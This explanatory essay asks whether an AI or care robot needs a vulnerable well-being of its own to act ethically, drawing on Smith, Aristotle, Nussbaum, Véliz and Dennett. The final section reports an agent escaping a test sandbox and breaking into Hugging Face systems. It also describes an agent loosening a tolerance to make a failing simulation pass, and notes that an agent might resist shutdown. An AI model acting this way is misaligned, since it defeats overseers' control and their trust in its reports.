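# Whether a machine needs a vulnerable well-being of its own to act ethically

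## What it means to check a case against one's own well-being

Machine ethics is the field of philosophy and AI research that studies whether artificial agents can recognise moral considerations and act on them, and how to build agents that do. Researchers disagree about what such an agent needs besides intelligence. Some philosophers, neuroscientists and roboticists hold that an agent can judge what it may do to others only if it can ask what the same treatment would do to itself, and that this requires a self that can be harmed. They say an ordinary program has no such self, because nothing goes well or badly for it. Their opponents think good information about people would be enough, whether or not the machine has any well-being of its own.

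Adam Smith argued in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) that we have no direct experience of what other people feel, so we can form an idea of it only by imagining what we would feel in their situation. He called this "changing places in fancy with the sufferer". The philosopher Carissa Véliz, in *Moral zombies* (2021), describes a recent version of this idea, an "internal moral lab" in which people imagine the pain or pleasure they might cause before they act, and flinch at the pain because they remember what pain is like. In this report, an agent runs *the check* when it imagines a possible situation, works out what that situation would do to its own well-being, and uses the result to judge what it may do to others.

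### A care robot and a man on the floor

A care robot in a home for old people might be carrying the evening medicines to a woman at the far end of a corridor when its camera picks up an old man lying on the floor of his room, awake but not getting up. The robot can finish the delivery, which will take another six minutes, or it can stop, call a nurse and stay with him, which will make the woman's tablets late. If its designers have built it to run the check, it then has four things to do.

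It must first represent the possible futures. The robot needs a model of the home that it can run forward: in one run it carries on down the corridor and the man is still on the floor six minutes later, colder, perhaps having tried to stand and fallen again; in the other a nurse arrives and the tablets are late. Roboticists already have machines that do this on a small scale. The robots in *Experiments in Artificial Culture* (2021) carry a simulator inside their control program, which typically tests thirty possible next actions and runs each one ten seconds into the future. (Ten seconds would be no help to the man on the floor, but the principle is the same.)

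Next, the program must put the robot in the man's place, so that the robot is the one lying on its side, wheels off the ground, while another machine rolls past the door on an errand. The same experiments include a roughly similar swap. One robot speaks aloud a sequence of actions that it has simulated but not carried out. A second robot hears this "story", substitutes itself for the first, and runs the sequence in its own simulator. This works because the two robots have the same internal machinery. A care robot and a man of eighty-five do not, so the designers would have to specify what in a robot corresponds to a human body part such as a hip.

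The machine must then work out how the situation would affect its own vulnerable well-being. For example, a robot lying on its side cannot reach its charger, so its battery runs down, and a motor that strains against the floor overheats. The program has to register these effects as bad for the robot, not merely as different readings. Much of the dispute is about whether a program can do that and what "bad for the robot" would mean.

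Finally, the robot must apply the result to the other person. It has to infer "lying there is bad for him" from "lying there would be bad for me", and then conclude "so I should not leave him there just to keep the tablets on schedule". A perfectly selfish agent could complete every earlier step and conclude only that it should avoid falling over. The robot could also misjudge what is bad for the man, because different things harm them. A cold floor may do him a lot of harm but does the robot none, and he might enjoy a warm bath that would ruin the robot. People make this kind of mistake too. Smith noticed that we pity the dead for lying in a cold grave and being forgotten, though neither can hurt them, because we imagine how we would feel if our own living minds were in their bodies.

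### The same case without the check

A robot can go to a patient's side without checking the case against any well-being of its own. *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017) presents an eldercare robot with six possible actions: charge, remind, engage, warn, notify and seek a task. The program scores each action on seven duties, which include honouring commitments, minimising harm to the patient, respecting the patient's autonomy and preventing immobility. It then uses a principle supported by worked cases to choose the preferable action from the pattern of scores. In one tabulated situation, *remind* scores +1 on honouring commitments and *notify* scores −2 on respecting autonomy, and the program selects *remind*. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) describes the simulated and physical versions that the team made.

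If a robot of this design detects a man lying still in the corridor, its scores change so that carrying on does badly on preventing harm and calling for help does well. If the principle ranks preventing harm above punctuality, the robot stops. The program never represents the robot itself lying on the floor. The table does include the robot's own condition, under a duty to maintain readiness, but a flat battery counts as a failure of duty, just as a forgotten reminder does.

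These designers have in mind something less crude than "rule-following" may suggest. Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson, in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), discuss a patient who asks a care robot for a fourth glass of wine. Respect for his autonomy favours pouring it, but the duty to prevent harm favours refusing. On their account, a learned principle should settle the conflict, with the doctor's instructions as an input. If she has asked to hear about heavy drinking, the robot contacts her and does not pour the wine.

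Another machine falls between the two designs, which makes it a useful test of what the check involves. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes a small robot heading for a target while a "human" (another small robot) moves towards a hole in the ground. In the design, the robot simulates every available action and scores the outcome for both parties: 0 for safe, 4 for a collision, and 10 for falling into the hole. If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe by default. Otherwise it takes the action that is safest for the human, even if that means a collision. The physical robots instead used a weighted sum of dangers and distances, with weights that gave much the same priorities. They turned a single "human" away from the hole every time. With two in danger, they saved at least one in about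 58% of runs and both in 9%.

This robot predicts the outcomes of its actions and has a figure for its own destruction, but it does not work out the human's loss from its own. The designers set the figure for a fall at 10 for both robot and human. Deleting the robot's own fate from the calculation would not change how its actions rank for the human's safety.

### Three things "its own well-being" could mean

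Whether the robot near the hole has a well-being depends on what "well-being" means. Writers in this debate use the term, or near equivalents, in at least three senses.

In the simplest sense, well-being is a stored number. A programmer adds a variable called "health", sets it to 100 and has it drop by 30 whenever the robot falls. The program can then choose actions that keep the number high. But the robot works exactly as well at 70 as at 100, and the programmer could rename the variable "debt" without changing anything else. Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, make this criticism of earlier systems labelled "homeostatic". Homeostasis keeps internal states, such as energy or temperature, within the range that a system needs to go on working. They object that the earlier systems kept certain arbitrary values within a set range, but their own operation was never exposed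 to the consequences of what they did.

On a more demanding reading, well-being is a *working condition*, a state whose decline impairs the machine. Suppose that a low battery slows the care robot's processor, and that a slow processor makes the robot worse at finding the charger. A drop in charge can then lead to further decline, which cannot happen with a "health" variable that has no effect on how the robot works. In the engineering literature, "vulnerability" has a narrower meaning than the everyday one of openness to harm. It means having internal states that become harder for the agent to restore as they decline.

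Man and colleagues built a small demonstration using a network that recognises handwritten digits. The digits 0 to 4 lower the network's learning rate, which governs how much it changes after each example, and the digits 5 to 9 raise it. At regular intervals, the program takes the network's guess about the current digit and simulates a version of the network with the learning rate that the guessed digit would produce. It compares this version on recent examples with one that leaves the digit alone, and "ingests" the digit only if the altered version classifies better. A wrong guess can therefore make the network worse at guessing next time. In effect, the program predicts the consequences for itself, but the demonstration includes no one else to whom it could extend that prediction.

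Much of the related work uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and gradually learns to favour the actions that bring the most reward over time. In the standard version, the designer decides in advance what earns a reward.

*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) describes an alternative in which the reward comes from the agent's internal condition. A single number, called the *drive*, combines the distances between the agent's internal states and where they should be. Whatever lowers the drive counts as a reward, so food rewards a hungry agent but penalizes an overfed one. A drive that tracks the battery powering the agent's sensors gives the agent a working condition to look after, while one that tracks a variable with no other function is just a stored number.

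On the richest reading, well-being is felt, and the robot on the floor would be in pain or frightened. This reading requires sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Véliz distinguishes sentience from consciousness in general, since one can conceive of a being that has experiences but no pleasure, pain or emotion. She and Smith clearly mean felt well-being. Man and colleagues link a working condition to feeling because they take feelings to be the mental expression of bodily states in organisms that can form mental states. Their theory is about organisms, and building the working condition into a machine does not by itself show that the machine feels anything.

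People on both sides often talk about *stakes*, meaning what an agent itself stands to gain or lose by how things turn out. They may mean the agent's working condition or what it feels, so it helps to check which one each time. The digit network has a working condition to lose, but nobody has shown that it feels anything.

### Could it, must it, should anyone build it?

The literature also tends to conflate three questions: whether an algorithm could perform the check, whether ethics requires it, and whether anyone should build a machine that performs it.

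Whether ethics requires the check, whether a machine could run it, and whether anyone should build such a machine are separate questions. Véliz holds that moral agency requires sentience and that present algorithms have none, which answers yes to the first question and, for current machines, no to the second. Someone else might grant that a machine could run the check, at least with a working condition in place of a feeling, but think it unnecessary because a good table of duties would get the man off the floor just as fast. A third person might believe that the check is both possible and necessary and still oppose building it, since a robot with a well-being to protect might protect it at our expense. Man and colleagues raise this worry about their own line of work.

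The questions also require different evidence. Showing that a network regulates its own learning rate tells us something about what algorithms can do, but nothing about whether a decent person needs the check. To answer that, one would study people.

### What ethics might require the check for

"Does ethics require it?" is still too loose, because the check might be necessary for one moral status and irrelevant to another.

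*Moral competence* is the ability to reliably recognise what matters morally in a situation, judge it well and act on that judgement. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor suggests testing a robot for it much as one tests a person, by comparing its decisions with human ones or asking it to justify them. He prefers asking for justifications because people so often disagree about the right answer. He adds that competence does not settle who gets to decide. Even if a robot is a good judge of what someone ought to have for dinner, she might reasonably want to choose for herself.

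A full *moral agent* is a being whose acts can be right or wrong and who can be held responsible for them. *Responsibility* here means being answerable to others and a proper target for praise and blame, which takes more than having caused something. If the care robot leaves the man on the floor because of a faulty sensor, it is causally responsible. Moor thinks robots short of full agency can have only this causal kind of responsibility, so we find the fault and repair it.

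A *moral patient* is a being that can itself be wronged. The old man is one, and still would be if dementia had left him unable to answer for his actions. A newborn baby is a patient but not an agent. The distinction matters particularly for the felt reading of well-being, because engineers who gave a robot real pain to make it a better agent would very probably also create a new patient.

Moor sorts ethical agents into four kinds, and the care home has room for all of them:

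- *Ethical impact agents* have effects that matter morally, whether or not anyone intended them. His example is a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. A trolley that happens to deliver medicines promptly would qualify.
- *Implicit ethical agents* have ethical considerations built into their design, usually for safety, like a cash machine that checks the account before paying out. A care robot that halts whenever it touches something soft belongs here.
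- *Explicit ethical agents* can identify and process ethical information across a variety of situations and work out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. The Andersons' robot is at least a candidate.
- *Full ethical agents* do all this and also have consciousness, free will and intentionality (roughly, mental states that are about something). The nurse is one.

In an earlier version of the essay, *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007), Moor allows that implicit and explicit agents may sometimes differ only in degree. He recommends that robot ethics aim for explicit agents, and thinks the field can make progress without settling whether a robot could ever be a full agent. That advice assumes that explicit and full agents are distinct, which Véliz denies.

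### Knowing a state and being moved by it

Empathy, which both sides appeal to, also has two forms. *Cognitive empathy* is knowing what state another being is in, without necessarily being moved by it. *Affective empathy* is having one's own state changed by the other's. A swindler who can tell exactly how lonely his victim is has plenty of cognitive empathy but may have no affective empathy. In the corridor, a robot that classifies the man's face and posture as "in pain" has at least a functional version of cognitive empathy. A robot has a functional version of affective empathy if detecting his distress raises its own drive, which it can then relieve by helping him.

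Smith came close to this distinction when he wrote that by changing places with the sufferer we come "either to conceive or to be affected by what he feels". He thought that both came from the imagination. Moor accepts that robots without empathy would sometimes overlook human needs, since much of our understanding of one another depends on our emotions. To compensate, he suggests giving the robot a theory of human needs, in effect a database, along with the outward signs to watch for. The robot could then infer the man's pain without feeling any. If Smith was right that we can form no idea of another's suffering except by imagining it as our own, the database would lack the understanding it was meant to supply.

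## The argument that understanding harm requires being open to harm

Smith thought we grasp other people's suffering by imagining it as our own. Some two thousand years earlier, Aristotle had argued in the *Rhetoric* that to pity someone, we must also think the same sort of thing could happen to us. He defines pity as pain at the sight of a destructive or painful evil that befalls someone who does not deserve it, and that we might expect to befall ourselves or a friend soon. On his account, people who think themselves immensely fortunate feel no pity, because they count safety from evil among the good things they have. Neither do the completely ruined, who suppose the worst has already happened, or the panic-stricken, who are too taken up with themselves. He expects pity from people between these extremes, such as those who have suffered and escaped, the old, the weak, the educated (who take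 long views), and anyone with parents, children or a wife to lose.

Jean-Jacques Rousseau based a programme of education on this idea in *Emile* (1762), his treatise on bringing up an imaginary boy. He writes that kings have no pity for their subjects "because they count on never being human beings" (translated by the philosopher Martha Nussbaum in *Upheavals of Thought*, 2001). He adds that the rich are hard on the poor because they do not fear poverty, and that a noble despises peasants because he will never be one. The boy's tutor should therefore teach him not to rely on birth, health or riches, and to see that he may tomorrow be in the same position as the man he helps today.

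Aristotle and Rousseau both make pity depend on what a person believes about himself. Rousseau thinks kings lack pity because they do not expect to suffer, although they too can fall ill and lose their thrones. The tutor's lessons correct this mistake. They would not help a machine that could not be harmed and represented itself accurately, because it would have no mistake to correct. A machine that wrongly represented itself as vulnerable, however, would meet Aristotle's condition for pity. So would an invulnerable machine with vulnerable friends, because Aristotle also counts danger to friends and family.

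Aristotle was also explaining pity, partly to help speakers arouse it. He did not claim that a person who feels no pity cannot recognise a wrong, and an ancient tradition denied that good people need pity. Nussbaum, in *Compassion: The Philosophical Debate*, traces this tradition to Socrates, who held that a good person cannot be harmed, and to the Greek and Roman Stoics, who thought compassion unworthy of both giver and receiver. The Stoic sage is about as close as ancient philosophy came to a moral agent who cannot be harmed.

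Nussbaum imagines the Stoic Seneca laughing at an aristocrat who weeps because his shipment of peacocks' tongues has not arrived, which seems fair. But Seneca would also withhold compassion from a badly undernourished village woman in India, because a Stoic does not think hunger very important, and most of us will think he is wrong. He could starve like anyone else, so the fault lies in his theory of what matters rather than in a lack of vulnerability.

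### What compassion consists of

Nussbaum holds that emotions are judgements about things that matter to one's own flourishing. She finds three beliefs in Aristotle's account of pity: that the suffering is serious, that the sufferer does not deserve it, and that one could suffer in a similar way oneself. She keeps the first two but replaces the third with what she calls the *eudaimonistic* judgement (from the Greek word for a flourishing life), that the sufferer is a significant part of one's own scheme of goals, someone whose good is to be promoted.

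One of her examples shows why it is not enough to believe that I could suffer as another person does. Someone points out a woman I don't know in the street and tells me that a drunk driver has just killed her only child. I may believe this, think it terrible and undeserved, know that I could suffer such a loss myself, and still walk on feeling nothing, because I am busy and she does not matter to me.

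Nussbaum uses gods as examples to argue that the belief is not necessary either. Zeus weeps for the dead Sarpedon, the Christian God pities mortals, and a bodhisattva (in Buddhism, a being far advanced towards enlightenment who works to free others) pities people still caught in suffering that he has escaped. She admits that these cases are tricky, because Sarpedon is Zeus's son, the Christian God suffers in the person of his own son, and the bodhisattva has been through the ills that he pities. She therefore imagines a truly omniscient and loving deity. It ought to know what human suffering means without thinking about its own prospects, and it would already care about that suffering, so it would not need the thought "this could happen to me".

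We find it hard to care about strangers unless we can connect them to things that already concern us, and the thought that we might share their fate often makes that connection. Nussbaum therefore calls this thought an epistemological aid, frequently an indispensable one for human beings. Her evidence is partly historical. The Nazis talked of Jews as vermin or cargo, which made the resemblance harder to see, but people sometimes saw it anyway. One man refused to take part in a shooting because there were children among the victims and he had three of his own. Cases like his show that the thought can move people, but not how often it does or that nothing else would have moved him.

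Nussbaum still connects compassion with vulnerability, writing that to feel it a person "must make herself vulnerable in the person of another". Aristotle held that pity follows from a sense of one's own exposure, but in Nussbaum's account concern for someone can come first and create exposure, because that person's losses now count as one's own. An agent with nothing else to lose could acquire a stake in this way. For the care robot, whether it can fall over would then matter less than whether the old man's recovery is one of its goals, though whether a robot has goals in Nussbaum's sense is a separate question. Other philosophers have also analysed compassion without requiring exposure. *Pity and Compassion as Social Virtues*, for instance, describes it as appreciating the other's suffering, being distressed by it, and being moved to help if possible.

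Alasdair MacIntyre gave vulnerability a different role in *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999). He complained that moral philosophers usually treat the sick and disabled as people to whom healthy reasoners might be kind, although everyone begins life helpless and most people will be ill, injured or frail at some point. He argued that we learn to reason for ourselves only because others look after us while we cannot. So we need virtues of "acknowledged dependence" as well as virtues of independence. These include giving to people who will never give anything back and receiving help without shame. He was criticising Aristotle's great-souled man, who likes to remember the favours he has done and forget those he has received.

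This argument is about what creatures like us owe and need. It starts from facts about human animals, so it does not establish what a different kind of agent would have to undergo to recognise a harm. Dependence is also less closely tied to suffering outside the human case. A program that runs on other people's electricity and learned everything from their writing depends on others as heavily as a baby does, but it may feel nothing.

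### Véliz's argument about moral zombies

Critics of AI sometimes link suffering to moral understanding in a single sentence. In *Fracking our humanity*, the rehabilitation doctor Edwin Jesudason (2023) writes that our own suffering enables us to respond to the suffering of others. Véliz argues for a similar claim and applies it directly to algorithms.

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that matches a conscious person molecule for molecule but has no experiences. A *moral zombie* gives to charity, protects the weak, and insults and betrays people just as we do, but never feels pain, guilt or sympathy. Existing algorithms only partly resemble moral zombies, since they match us at some tasks and not others. Véliz accepts that we can conceive of a moral zombie doing good and harm, as a hurricane does harm, but denies that we can coherently think of it as a moral agent.

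She does not number her premises, but they come out roughly like this:

1. To understand what it means to inflict pain on someone, one must have experienced pain.
2. A being that cannot feel cannot value anything.
3. A being that does not value anything cannot act for moral reasons.
4. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons and be answerable for what it does.

The last three premises imply that nothing without sentience is a moral agent. The first premise is about knowledge, and Véliz illustrates it with a zombie standing on a woman's foot. She asks it to move because it is hurting her, and it moves. Véliz doubts that a zombie that has never felt pain is responding to the reason she gave.

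The premises about value concern motivation. An AI that feels nothing can have "values" only as items on a list, perhaps with a numerical weight for each. A robot might offer to carry a woman's heavy shopping, but in Véliz's view it would treat her struggle as an instruction to help rather than a reason to help, because it has no desire to relieve her and no idea how aching arms feel. Véliz follows David Hume, who held that beliefs alone never move us to act morally and that we also need sentiments. She takes from the philosopher Nomy Arpaly the idea that agents deserve praise when they act for the reasons that make the act right.

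The argument so far concerns full moral agency, but Véliz also makes the bolder claim that without sentience we will never get an agent that can identify ethical problems and respond to them adequately. The four premises do not establish this claim about moral competence, because a being might reliably do the right thing without acting *for* the right reasons.

### Harms that the judge will never suffer

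People regularly recognise harms that they have never suffered and never could, which is an obvious difficulty for the premise about knowledge. Véliz anticipates this, acknowledging that someone who has never given birth can feel for a woman in labour and want to relieve her pain. Closer experience helps, she says, but some sense of what pleasure and pain are like is enough. This is a sensible concession, since men can be competent obstetricians, but it raises the question of how much a general acquaintance with pain contributes to understanding a particular harm.

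In several of Nussbaum's cases, asking how a harm would affect one's own well-being does little to show how bad it is for someone else. Suppose that a professional wind player slightly injures his lip. Most people would find the same injury trivial, so an observer who asked only how much a sore lip would affect her own well-being would misjudge its effect on his. She has to know that he depends on his lip for his career and self-expression, and to think that losing those would be terrible for anyone. In an example from Adam Smith, a man who has lost his reason laughs and sings, unaware that anything is wrong. He feels no anguish for us to imagine, so Smith has to ask what we would feel in his condition if, impossibly, we could still judge it with our present minds. The undernourished woman in the village is similar, because she believes she is living a good life and has never known what it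 is to feel healthy.

In these cases the onlooker judges correctly by relying on a view about what human beings need. Past pain may have helped her form that view, but she does not judge from the pain itself. Someone could fix the check by imagining an equally important loss in her own life, but to choose the right loss she must already know how much the injury matters to the musician.

Nussbaum also describes a privileged person who struggles to understand what another group has suffered and decides to rely on the estimate of qualified members of that group. She insists that the privileged person is still making a judgement, which is that the members' estimate is the one to use. A machine that relied on good testimony about human suffering would be doing something similar on a much larger scale.

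Véliz could answer that the person who defers already knows what it is for something to hurt, and learns from testimony which things are bad for these people and how bad they are. A being that had never felt anything might have all the same estimates without any idea of what they measure. This seems right, because feeling pain teaches something about it that a description can't. But it doesn't follow that the estimates must contain errors, or that anyone who acts on them will act badly.

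### Understanding fully and judging correctly

Véliz comes closest to taking that step in her reply to what she calls the functional equivalence objection. It holds that a machine that responds to moral reasons, minimises harm and changes its behaviour in response to criticism is a moral agent, because moral agency requires nothing more. Her more important answer is that calling machines moral agents would let the people responsible for them avoid accountability. She also doubts that anyone will ever build such a machine.

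She argues that ethics is closer to a skill than to a set of rules. Programmers can give an algorithm only *proxies* for moral reasons, which are stand-ins that usually accompany those reasons. For example, they might tell it not to make people cry, as a proxy for not making them suffer, but then it won't vaccinate a child. They can add an exception for vaccines, but on her view the program is still following the proxy and will go wrong when it meets a case nobody wrote an exception for.

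This is a good argument against crude rules, but less clearly one for sentience. A program that learns from many judged cases does not work through a list of exceptions. It may learn the wrong pattern, but testing it on new cases can reveal that. Feelings are also proxies, and they can mislead. In Véliz's own example, remembered pain alone would lead the nurse to put the syringe down as soon as the toddler began to scream. She carries on because she knows from medicine what the vaccine prevents.

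Jesudason's commentary also illustrates the difference between understanding and accuracy. It responds to a proposal to use AI to predict what care patients would want when they can no longer say. His practical objection is that people waver about such things and nobody could check most of the answers. His main worry is ethical, because he thinks deliberating together on behalf of someone who cannot is one of the privileges that make us human. Even if he is right about that, the program could still predict a patient's wishes better than her family does.

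Some arguments for human judgement in medicine do not rest on the capacity to suffer. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Make High-Stakes Decisions?*, DeVita considers an overwhelmed emergency department where doctors have to keep revising their priorities as casualties arrive. He thinks the mixture of facts and moral claims is too complex for a machine to compute, and he traces the doctors' moral knowledge to long experience of living among other people. If he is right, a machine that felt pain but had no social life would be no better able to make these decisions.

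### Valuing without feeling

The premise that something that cannot feel cannot value anything depends heavily on what "value" means. If valuing something includes having feelings about it, the premise is true by definition but does not show how an unfeeling machine would behave. If valuing something means treating it as important, by protecting it and giving up other aims for its sake, the premise needs an argument.

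Véliz quotes the philosopher David Shoemaker, who writes that without emotional investment "all options are on an equal footing". That may well be true of a person, but it is plainly false as a description of how the Andersons' eldercare robot behaves, because its duty scores put some options well above others. Véliz can reply that the ranking belongs to the designers. She says that algorithms cannot assess the goals they are given. A killer robot cannot become a pacifist, and the algorithms that find customers for poor-quality for-profit colleges by searching for vulnerable people in the poorest postal codes do not assess whether they should.

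These examples show that programs with fixed goals lack something, but they do not establish that it is feeling. The moral zombie would isolate feeling, because by definition it has none yet resigns on principle as often as we do. Véliz is noticeably more cautious when she discusses whether zombies are autonomous. She finds it "unclear" that their motives are their own and "questionable" that they respond to reasons, at least in some moral cases. She later calls them incoherent as moral agents, but this relies on the premise that what cannot feel cannot value, which is the point in dispute.

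The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AIs would develop "basic drives" to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources. A critic of Véliz's premise might think it a small step from such drives to moral motivation. Véliz answers that the word "drive" is misleading, because humans are moved by drives they feel, whereas a "driven" algorithm only does what its designers built it to do, sometimes in ways they did not expect. The same answer would apply to the drive in homeostatic reinforcement learning, since a number can rise as the battery runs down without being unpleasant.

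The other objection is that algorithms fall short only because they are not yet intelligent enough. Véliz replies with Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. More intelligence therefore does not guarantee better values. This is a fair reply, but the thesis also allows for a very intelligent machine that feels nothing and whose final goal is to protect people. Véliz would have to say that such a goal is not a value, which brings back the dispute over what "value" means.

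Véliz also points to psychopaths, who may be highly intelligent and can report what other people think is wrong without any conviction of their own. She recognises that psychopaths feel pain, so they show that sentience is not enough for moral agency. She claims only that it is necessary, and allows that moral emotions such as guilt and compassion may be necessary too. On her account, then, making a machine able to suffer might not make it ethical, because it could still be indifferent to us.

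The premises about value depend on Hume's theory of motivation, and readers who reject the theory have little reason to accept them. A follower of Kant thinks that recognising a duty can itself move an agent to act. Véliz cites Kant on self-government but does not argue against him on motivation. Ordinary cases also suggest that people can act from duty with little feeling. A nurse at the end of a twelve-hour night shift may feel nothing for the patient she is turning, and turn him because otherwise he will get bedsores. Most people would say that she acts for a moral reason. A Humean will say that she cares about him in a settled way, and that this caring grew out of things she felt on other days. That may be right, but it would mean that the feeling that matters can be in the past.

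### Having suffered and being able to suffer

Even if all four premises are true, they do not show that a moral agent must be vulnerable. The argument about knowledge is about whether an agent *has felt* pain. Véliz defines sentience as a capacity, so her conclusion is about whether the agent *can feel* pain. An agent is vulnerable if it *could still be harmed*. These three properties are easy to confuse because human beings nearly always have all of them.

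If a surgeon took a treatment that left her permanently unable to feel pain or suffer injury, it seems that she would still know the next morning what it would be like for a patient to wake up during an operation, because she would remember pain. Nussbaum's bodhisattva is in much the same position, since he has experienced the ills he pities and no longer expects any. The internal moral lab that Véliz describes also relies on remembered pain, so an agent could run at least this version of the check without facing any further harm.

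Aristotle is not entirely consistent about whether we must expect misfortune to feel pity. His definition requires us to expect a similar evil, and he says the completely ruined feel no pity because they expect nothing worse. But he ends his account of the pitying state of mind by saying that we feel pity when we either remember such misfortunes happening to us or those close to us, or expect them to happen. On that wording, the surgeon's memory would be enough for pity.

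After twenty years without even a headache, she might become careless about other people's pain, as Rousseau's kings are. That is a reasonable guess about human psychology, which studies of people could support or refute, but it does not follow from what it is to understand pain. More exposure to harm does not obviously lead to more concern, either. Aristotle's panic-stricken people are thoroughly exposed and pity nobody, and Rousseau remarks elsewhere in *Emile* that while we are suffering we pity only ourselves.

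A machine could also be vulnerable without experiencing suffering. The digit-reading network of Man and colleagues is vulnerable in the engineering sense, but if it feels nothing, then by Véliz's premise about knowledge it does not understand pain. Engineers may have other good reasons to build vulnerable machines, but Véliz's argument supports building them only if the machines can also feel.

Conversely, a machine that really felt pain could satisfy her premise and still be very hard to damage, if it had spare parts for everything and a copy of itself in another city. Anything that can feel pain can at least be hurt, so sentience brings a limited kind of vulnerability, but not the ageing, fragile body or possibility of death that Aristotle and MacIntyre had in mind.

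The claim that remains is therefore about sentience, and it has a weaker and a stronger version. The weaker version, which is better supported, is that an agent that has never felt anything does not know what suffering is like. The stronger version is that such an agent cannot be a moral agent, which also requires accepting the Humean view that without feeling there is no valuing and no acting for moral reasons. Openness to future harm has a smaller role, in that it often helps people care about strangers. These arguments do not show that moral competence requires knowing what suffering is like. The care robot might well not know how it feels to lie on a cold floor and still stop to help an old man lying there.

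## The argument that an invulnerable agent cannot be held to account

Suppose the care robot delivers the tablets first and tells the man on the floor it will be back in ten minutes. A nurse who said this and never came back could lose her job, but it is harder to say what the robot could lose. Some philosophers conclude that an agent with nothing to lose cannot really make a promise, however well it understands how lying on a cold floor harms an old man.

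### Dennett's robot contract

In *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?*, the philosopher Dennett (2019) recalls challenging his students at Tufts University to specify a robot that could sign a binding contract with a person on its own behalf, rather than for a human owner. The difficulty was that the robot would need to have, and deserve, the legal status of a morally responsible agent, which small children do not have. Dennett did not see understanding the clauses or holding the pen as the obstacle.

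Dennett allows that a machine could in principle be as autonomous as any person, but objects that robots, like Superman, are "too invulnerable to be able to make a credible promise". Prison would barely inconvenience an AI unless engineers first gave it a wanderlust that it could not switch off. He doubts that they could make this foolproof against a cunning machine that knew its own workings. Dismantling the machine would not kill it if someone had kept its software. He compares this to a person with weekly backups, who could dive off a high bridge on Saturday and be restored on Sunday from Friday night's copy.

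Dennett gives no numbers, but a small game shows how the reasoning works. A roofer asks for £5,000 in advance for a job that will cost him £3,000 to do. If he does the work he makes £2,000, and if he disappears with the money he makes £5,000, so he gains £3,000 by breaking his promise. Suppose that a cheat has a 50% chance of getting caught, and that getting caught costs him £10,000 in fines and lost trade. Cheating then has an expected penalty of £5,000, which is more than the £3,000 he would gain, so even a completely selfish roofer mends the roof. In general, he keeps his promise when

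*chance of penalty × size of penalty > gain from breaking the promise.*

If the roofer is a robot that no penalty can harm, the penalty is effectively zero. Better policing makes no difference, because it only raises the chance of being caught. The robot would take the £5,000 without delivering a sound roof. Expecting this, a householder who values a sound roof at £7,000 will not hire it. She loses a £2,000 benefit and the robot loses a £2,000 profit, so its invulnerability leaves both worse off.

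### What counts as a loss

A penalty in this game is anything the agent would rather avoid, and it doesn't have to hurt. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, similarly uses "wants" to mean only that a system behaves in complex ways that tend to bring about some state of affairs, whether or not it feels anything when it fails. A robot that aims to mend as many roofs as possible would rather avoid losing its customers. With ten more jobs in prospect at £2,000 each, a ruined reputation would cost it £20,000, and a backup of its software would not bring the customers back.

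An AI might be able to start again under another name. Copying therefore makes it harder to tell who made a promise and to punish whoever made it. *How to Count AIs* proposes a legal form called the "A-corp" for identifying AIs.

Companies are a problem for Dennett's argument because they can sign contracts although they have no bodies and feel no pain. Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving AIs the same basic private-law rights, including the rights to make contracts and hold property. If an AI held property, a court could take it. Dennett could reply that we trust companies because the people behind them can lose their savings or go to prison, which is partly true. But a supplier usually wants to know whether the company has money, and may never learn who owns its shares.

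To be held to account, then, an agent needs something to lose, though this may be much less than a mortal body. Present AI systems often lack even that. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) observes that AI agents do not by default value money or freedom, so it is unclear how fines or imprisonment would deter them. Designers could try to make them care about such things, but an agent that valued its freedom might also resist being shut down.

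Vulnerability is also not enough to make a promise credible. People can be hurt, yet a commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that they cannot credibly promise to honour rights protecting the wellbeing of advanced AIs.

### Trust without penalties

We rely on many things that we cannot punish. A time lock keeps a bank vault shut until nine in the morning, and a robber who knows how it works will believe that the manager cannot open it early. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as credible when others believe that whoever made it will follow through, and a threatened penalty is only one reason to believe that. The paper suggests that an AI system could become more trustworthy by credibly committing to erase any private information it receives, but warns that such commitments can prevent recourse when the stakes are high and can enable extortion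 as well as cooperation.

A track record is another reason to trust an agent, and a machine's is easier to establish because software is easy to copy. An engineer can run a thousand copies of a robot's program through a thousand simulated jobs, including some in which cheating looks safe, while a householder cannot watch her roofer handle a thousand deposits before she hands over her own. The results are good evidence only if the simulations resemble the real work and the program behaves the same way outside them. Giving the robot something to fear would not show whether the tests meet those conditions.

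DeBardeleben (2026) argues in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* that trust in AI agents has to come largely from the arrangements around them. In his example, an agent assigned to rescue a failed physics simulation could get the program to finish by loosening a numerical tolerance, but this might hide a real fault in the physics. A scientist tempted to do the same knows that it could later damage her career. Engineers can retrain or restrict the agent afterwards, but in his view that is only engineering feedback, because the agent had no career to lose when it made the choice. He therefore wants to limit what the agent may change, keep its changes reversible, and have something other than the agent approve and audit them.

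Such arrangements can fail. DeBardeleben describes an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026 during which an agent escaped from the test environment meant to make it safe to run. It escaped through an unknown software vulnerability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions. The incident shows that trust based on design is unreliable when the design is flawed. It doesn't show that sanctions would have worked better, because human institutions that rely on punishment also fail regularly.

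Dennett might say that all this is reliance rather than trust. Nobody accepts a promise from a time lock, and if the lock fails we complain to the manufacturer. That seems right, so his argument can still hold as a claim about who can be party to a promise, but it is much less convincing as a prediction of which machines will do what they are supposed to.

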